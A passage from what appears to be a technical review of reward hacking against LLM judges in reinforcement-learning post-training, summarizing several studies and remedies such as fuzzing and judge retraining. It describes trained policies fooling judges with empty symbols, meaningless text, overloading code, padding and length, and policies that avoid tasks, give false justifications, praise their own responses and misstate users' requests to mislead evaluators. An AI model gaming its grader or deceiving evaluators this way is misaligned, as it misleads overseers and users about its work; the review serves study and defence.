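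The same judge failed on two other datasets. On a harder set of mathematics problems, the scores separated at step 400, and the best benchmark average was 55.5, against 58.7 with the program alone. On general science questions, they separated after about 200 steps. The policy then scored 35.9 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 36.4 before training and 41.4 with the program alone.

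GPT-4o was not a fully independent grader, because its labels had also influenced the fine-tuned judge. But shared mistakes would have kept the two judges' scores close, so the fact that they still diverged makes the result more convincing. Two people had checked GPT-4o's verdicts on 1,000 answers and agreed with it almost perfectly (a kappa of 0.93), though those were ordinary answers, not exploits.

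### Why the fixed test gave no warning

The fixed test contains only attempted solutions written by models, so it can miss errors the judge makes on other kinds of output. For example, a judge that passed every blank answer would lose no accuracy on a test without blank answers. Training keeps sampling new outputs and makes the rewarded ones more common, so a type of output that the judge wrongly passes can be rare at first and dominate later.

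Testing the program and the judge together would have been even less informative. On problems from the same collection as the training data, 98.3% of the answers the combined grader passed were correct with the fine-tuned judge, and 98.6% with the untrained one. The combined grader accepted 97.3% of the correct answers with the fine-tuned judge and 96.8% with the untrained one.

Huang and colleagues then tested the judges on deliberately bad answers. They paired each of 471 problems and its reference with 13 kinds of worthless answer. The table shows the percentage of answers a judge passed for three of these kinds.

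| Judge | Empty symbols | Meaningless text | Opening that vouches for the answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained, 1.5B | 23.6 | 20.8 | 21.7 |
| Fine-tuned, 1.5B | 29.5 | 10.6 | 35.0 |
| xVerify-3B, a specialized judge | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.4 | 0.0 | 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 18.9 | 5.1 | 4.5 |

Fine-tuning made the small judge easier to fool with symbols and reassuring openings. The judge accepted meaningless text half as often after fine-tuning, but the policy trained with this judge also learned to produce such text. Larger judges were not reliably harder to fool either, since the 72-billion-parameter mathematics model accepted almost a fifth of the empty symbols.

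The untrained judge accepted nearly a quarter of the empty symbols, but the policy never exploited this. Huang and colleagues suspect that the policy was too weak to find the flaw. That doesn't fully explain it, because the same policy found a similar flaw in the fine-tuned judge. The trick may also have worked too rarely, since a policy that already passes half the time would do worse by switching to a symbol that passes a quarter of the time. The fine-tuned judge may have almost always accepted one particular form of output, which an average over many forms would not show. The two judges' prompts also differed, at least in the fixed test, where only the fine-tuned judge's prompt included the question.

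xVerify returns a verdict without writing out any reasoning. When the researchers used it in a training run, the reward never differed from GPT-4o's score by more than 0.004. The policy scored 21.7 on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, at the end of this run, compared with 20.4 at the best stage of the run with the untrained judge. They argue that a judge that reasons in writing gives the output more chances to steer it. But xVerify is also twice as large as the fine-tuned judge and learned from different data, so the experiment doesn't show that leaving out the reasoning made the difference.

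### Overloading the judge

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes an exploit that also worked against a judge that could see the right answer. Gaia2 is a benchmark for AI agents, models that carry out tasks by using software, in this case a simulated smartphone with email, a calendar and other apps. For each task, people have written down the correct state-changing actions, such as sending a certain message. A program checks details that must be exact, such as which email the agent replied to, and a judge compares free text, such as the body of a message, with the text in the stored action.

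Some tasks only require the agent to find information, so the only action to check is its final message to the user. When Froger and colleagues used the checker as a reward, the policy learned to put increasingly complex code in this message, which overwhelmed the judge and led it to pass wrong answers. The researchers don't report how common the exploit became or how much it reduced the real success rate.

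### A preference for length

MiniMax's judge favored long outputs over concise ones that might have been better, regardless of the quality of their reasoning. It did so even though it could always compare a rollout with a known correct answer or, on open-ended prompts, a reference answer.

According to *MiniMax-M1*, MiniMax first tried to remove the bias before training the policy. It gave the judge examples that varied more in length, source and quality, added examples designed to expose the judge's weaknesses, and refined the judge's architecture. The bias often returned anyway once reinforcement learning began.

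Even a mild preference for length in the judge can have a large effect. Suppose the longer of two equally good rollouts beats the reference 55% of the time and the shorter one 45%. Chance will often favour the shorter rollout within a single group, but over thousands of groups training will favour longer answers. Nearly every prompt allows a longer answer, so this error resembles the widely shared errors that spread most in Li and colleagues' experiment. Longer answers may also contain more useful information, so a rise in length alone is not evidence of reward hacking.

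### Misleading the judge

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, studied judges that score an answer from 0 to 9 without a reference. They treated the verdicts of a strong model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of correctness and fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce them. Only some of these judges reasoned before giving a score. They then used the small judges to train policies on open-ended requests for up to 1,200 steps, with the strong model as the independent grader.

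Judges that didn't reason led to reward hacking at every size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Larger judges only delayed it and let the strong model's scores peak higher first. Most policies trained with these judges eventually received the maximum score of 9 from their own judge while the strong model's scores fell. The table shows how closely five judges agreed with the strong model before policy training, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, and how the strong model's scores changed afterwards.

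| Judge | Agreement with the strong model | Strong model's scores during policy training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with the strong model's rubrics | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning, trained only on the strong model's scores | 86.0 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning, taught with the strong model's reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |
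| 4B, reasoning, taught with the strong model's reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |

As in Huang and colleagues' study, a judge's accuracy on a fixed test did not predict whether it would succeed. The judge with the highest agreement was among those that failed, and the one with the lowest seemed to succeed.

The policy's success was only apparent. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 outputs of an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. In all of them, the policy avoided the task, gave a false justification for doing so and said its own response was good. The strong model gave these responses high scores. The policy's scores had risen slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, probably because it had found this strategy by then.

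These results seem to contradict Huang and colleagues' advice to prefer judges that don't write out their reasoning, but the tasks were different. xVerify only had to decide whether a short answer matched a reference, which may take little reasoning. Liu and colleagues' judges assessed the quality of whole responses with no reference, which is harder to do without reasoning. Neither study shows that reasoning makes a judge safe or unsafe in general.

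### Measuring the damage exactly

In all these cases, the independent grader was a model or a person who could be wrong. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which a program can calculate the true score of every rollout. A set of access rules allows or blocks an action according to ten features, such as the user's role and the tool involved, and the policy has to explain which features led to the decision. The features have 124,416 combinations of values, few enough for a program to check them all and find every minimal set of features that settles the decision.

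The true score combines two measures. Precision is the share of the cited features that matter, and recall is the share of a minimal set that the explanation cites. The score is their harmonic mean, minus penalties for excessive length and for naming the wrong decision:

2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If three features determine the decision and the explanation cites exactly those, it scores 1. If it also cites five irrelevant features, its precision falls to 3/8 and its score to 0.55.

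Arunkumar and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter policy with the exact checker and with deliberately flawed ones, and they scored every rollout with the exact checker. The policy's true score was 0.731 before training.

| Checker used as the reward | What it overlooks | Its score after training | True score after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact | Nothing | 0.871 | 0.871 |
| Sufficiency: do the cited features settle the decision? | Irrelevant features | 0.940 | 0.667 |
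| Recall only | Irrelevant features | 0.974 | 0.692 |
| Decision only | All the reasons | 1.000 | 0.714 |

With the second and third checkers, the policy learned to cite more features. In two runs with the sufficiency checker, the average number rose from about 6 to 7.5 and from about 5 to 8.6. The answers' word count didn't increase, so monitoring length alone would have missed the exploit. The last checker passed nearly every rollout. In 137 of 150 training steps, every rollout in the group got the same reward, so the policy learned nothing from those steps.

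The researchers also looked for a way to predict the damage, which they define as the true score after training with the exact checker minus the true score after training with the flawed one. They fitted

damage ≈ β × s × u

where s is the probability that the checker prefers the worse of two explanations and u is the share of training steps in which the group was not uniform. The factor β was 1.81 for checkers that gave too much credit on average and 0.77 for those that gave too little. With s = 0.2 and u = 0.6, the predicted damage is 0.22 for the first kind and 0.09 for the second.

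These numbers shouldn't be used for forecasting. In ten further runs with other software, models and settings, the sufficiency checker always caused some damage, but the damage ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with the original average of 0.218. Three of the ten results were within two standard errors of zero. Generous checkers again did more harm than strict ones for the same s and u, but both factors were much smaller. None of the several explanations tested accounted for the difference in size.

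In one run, the checker used a language model only to list the features that an explanation cited, and a program compared the list with the exact solution. The policy ended at 0.865, as good as with the exact checker. It may therefore be safer to have a judge only read the answer and let a program do the comparison than to ask the judge for a verdict. This was a single run, though, and many tasks have no solution that a program can compare with a list.

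### Which exploits a reference answer blocks

The five cases differ in what the grader could see.

| Case | What the grader could compare with | What the policy learned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Huang and colleagues | Correct answer | Empty or meaningless answers |
| Froger and colleagues | Correct action | Complex code in a message |
| *MiniMax-M1* | Correct answer or reference answer | Longer answers |
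| Liu and colleagues | No answer | Misleading claims about the task and the response |
| Arunkumar and colleagues | Exact solution, though flawed checkers used only part of it | Too many reasons |

A correct reference mainly helps the judge reject answers that are fluent but wrong. If a rollout contains a persuasive argument that the train journey takes four hours, a judge without a reference has to find the error, while one given the reference "3 hours" only has to notice that the answers differ. Xiang and colleagues found that a correct reference roughly halved the error rate on mathematics, which fits this explanation.

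The reference helps only if the judge actually compares the answer with it. Huang and colleagues' judge passed blank answers, even though a blank differs from "3 hours" as clearly as "4 hours" does. The reference also can't stop the judge from favoring irrelevant features such as length. Match judging limits the effect of length if the judge sees only the final answer, as in Su and colleagues' design. In comparison judging, the judge sees the whole response, and a long one has the same unfair advantage over any reference. If ties count as success, the policy can also earn undeserved reward when the judge can't pick a winner.

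A judge that only checks whether the reference appears in the rollout will pass "Phobos, Europa or Titan" as a moon of Mars, the same mistake the recall-only checker makes. The remedy for this padding is to give the judge a separate rule to fail answers with wrong additions.

When a judge compares a policy's answer with a reference answer, the policy can make the reference look worse. Liu and colleagues tested their policies on Arena-Hard, a benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares each answer with a baseline model's answer. One policy had trained with an 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge that compared rollouts with one another. On Arena-Hard, it misstated the user's request by adding requirements that its own response met. GPT-4.1 tended to accept these requirements as the user's and mark the baseline down for missing them.

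None of these studies trained a policy against the same judge with and without a reference, so we can only infer from separate cases which exploits a reference blocks.

### Repairing the judge

Froger and colleagues applied the same style check to the agent's message in every task. In their follow-up experiments, the check stopped the exploit and prevented further reward hacking, but they give no figures for this or for how many good messages it rejected. The benchmark's checker agreed with human labels on 98% of 450 trajectories, but this was again a fixed test. A style check can help with outputs that look strange, but it would probably do little against a well-written message that misrepresents the task. Since a language model performs the check, a policy may also learn to fool it.

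MiniMax instead monitored for length bias throughout training. When outputs grew longer without improving in task success or depth of reasoning, it recalibrated the judge immediately. It also limited extreme rewards to reduce the influence of superficial features such as length. *MiniMax-M1* gives no numbers for these steps either. Such monitoring catches only faults that the developer already suspects. It also needs a separate measure of task success, which is hardest to get for open-ended prompts, where length bias matters most. Recalibration changes what the reward means, so the average reward may fall afterwards simply because the judge no longer passes outputs that should have failed.

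A developer can look for weaknesses before training starts. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, adapts fuzzing, a method of testing software with large numbers of deliberately awkward inputs. The procedure has four steps:

1. Start from tasks with known answers and generate variations, such as a contradictory answer or a correct number that appears only in passing. Each variation carries a label that states whether it is correct.
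2. Run the checker and a stricter version of it on the same variations.
3. Collect the cases that the first accepts and the second rejects.
4. Add a check for the most common kind of mistake, and repeat with new variations.

Ray tested checkers with planted mistakes. One mathematics checker took the first number in the response as the answer and accepted 83% of the wrong answers. Requiring a marked final answer reduced this to 23%. Adding a check for contradictory answers made no further difference, but then tightening the numerical tolerance reduced it to zero. In 94 of 100 trials, a search through ready-made answers needed at most two attempts to find a wrong one that the faulty checker accepted.

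A simple search that repeatedly kept and varied the best-rewarded answers ended with an average reward of 0.967 from the faulty checker, but only 15.4% of its answers were correct. With the strict checker, the average reward was 0.762 and 76.2% of the answers were correct.

Ray points out that a stricter checker may reject correct answers because it accepts fewer formats. That didn't happen in a small test of two existing mathematics checkers. The looser one accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers, the stricter one accepted none, and both accepted all 40 correct ones. A third program, which checks structured data, rejected all 80 of its wrong inputs, but only because it couldn't read any of them. For the same reason, anyone fuzzing a judge should count unreadable verdicts separately from rejections.

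Ray planted the mistakes, used programs as checkers and trained no language model, so the rates don't show how vulnerable a real judge is. Huang and colleagues' test with worthless answers is better evidence of that. It flagged both small judges as vulnerable, although the policy exploited only the fine-tuned one, and it correctly suggested that the policy wouldn't exploit xVerify. A bad result is therefore reason to fix the judge, even though training might have gone well anyway, but the test can only clear a judge for the kinds of answer it includes.

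Another remedy is to keep training the judge on the policy's current outputs. Huang and colleagues' judge was trained on another model's attempts at mathematics, and Liu and colleagues deliberately left outputs from a model like their policies out of their judge's training data. Neither judge was trained on the strange outputs it later had to grade. Su and colleagues trained their judge on outputs from a changing policy, but they collected all of them before first using the judge as a reward. Regular retraining would expose the judge to new exploits soon after they appear.

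Whether retraining the judge on the policy's new outputs works depends on who labels them. In Huang and colleagues' run, GPT-4o marked the empty answers as wrong, so its labels could have trained the judge to reject them. In Liu and colleagues' run, the strong model rated the misleading outputs highly, and a judge trained on those ratings would have kept rewarding them.

Liu and colleagues also found that a KL penalty didn't prevent reward hacking with judges that didn't reason, and neither did giving such a judge rubrics. They rewrote the strong model's prompt several times and added rules that described the policy's strategy, but the strong model still failed to recognize the strategy.

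### When the independent grader is fooled too

A separate grader is useful only if its mistakes differ from the judge's. Suppose it wrongly passes 10% of bad outputs. If its errors are unrelated to the judge's, it will catch 90% of the judge's false positives. But if it shares a weakness that the policy has learned to exploit, it may catch none of the resulting outputs, even though it still passes only 10% of ordinary bad outputs.

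Liu and colleagues' experiments suggest one way such a weakness can be shared. The strong model detected reward hacking when the judge had learned only from the strong model's scores, but not when the judge had also learned from its written reasoning. That judge may have come to evaluate answers so much like the strong model that the same answers fooled both. The amount of reasoning also mattered, since a judge taught with very short reasoning, about 43 tokens per verdict, led to reward hacking that the strong model could still detect.

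A model that plays no part in training can have the same weakness. GPT-4.1 was not used to train the judges, and on Arena-Hard it compared two answers instead of scoring one. The table shows the scores of the two Llama policies, in percent, alongside those of two much stronger models.

| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama policy, scoring judge | 89.6 | 39.1 |
| Llama policy, comparing judge | 90.8 | 86.2 |
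| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2 | 55.9 |
| o3 | 92.4 | 86.8 |

On creative writing, both 8-billion-parameter policies scored above Gemini 2.5 by misleading GPT-4.1. Policies that started from two Qwen models did not do as well on the benchmark, so the strategy doesn't work for every policy. OpenAI developed both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, which may have made their weaknesses more alike. A grader from another developer might have detected the problem, but the study doesn't test this.

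People found the exploit by reading the outputs, which takes little effort when an exploit is common. If 5% of outputs use a trick, a random sample of 100 has a 99.4% chance of containing at least one example. If only 1% do, the chance is 63%. Reading samples from just before and just after a sudden jump in reward is more efficient, since reward rose sharply in the runs by Huang and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues when the policy found an exploit.

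As another safeguard, a developer can include some prompts with short, checkable answers and score them with a program instead of the judge. This catches a policy that has begun to give empty answers to every prompt, but not one that misleads the judge only on open-ended requests.

Even an exact score can hide an exploit if it combines several measures. Arunkumar and colleagues tested their trained models on unseen real access rules. The model that had learned to cite too many features got the highest combined score, 0.779, because most of the features in these rules did matter, but its precision was only 0.702, tied for the lowest.
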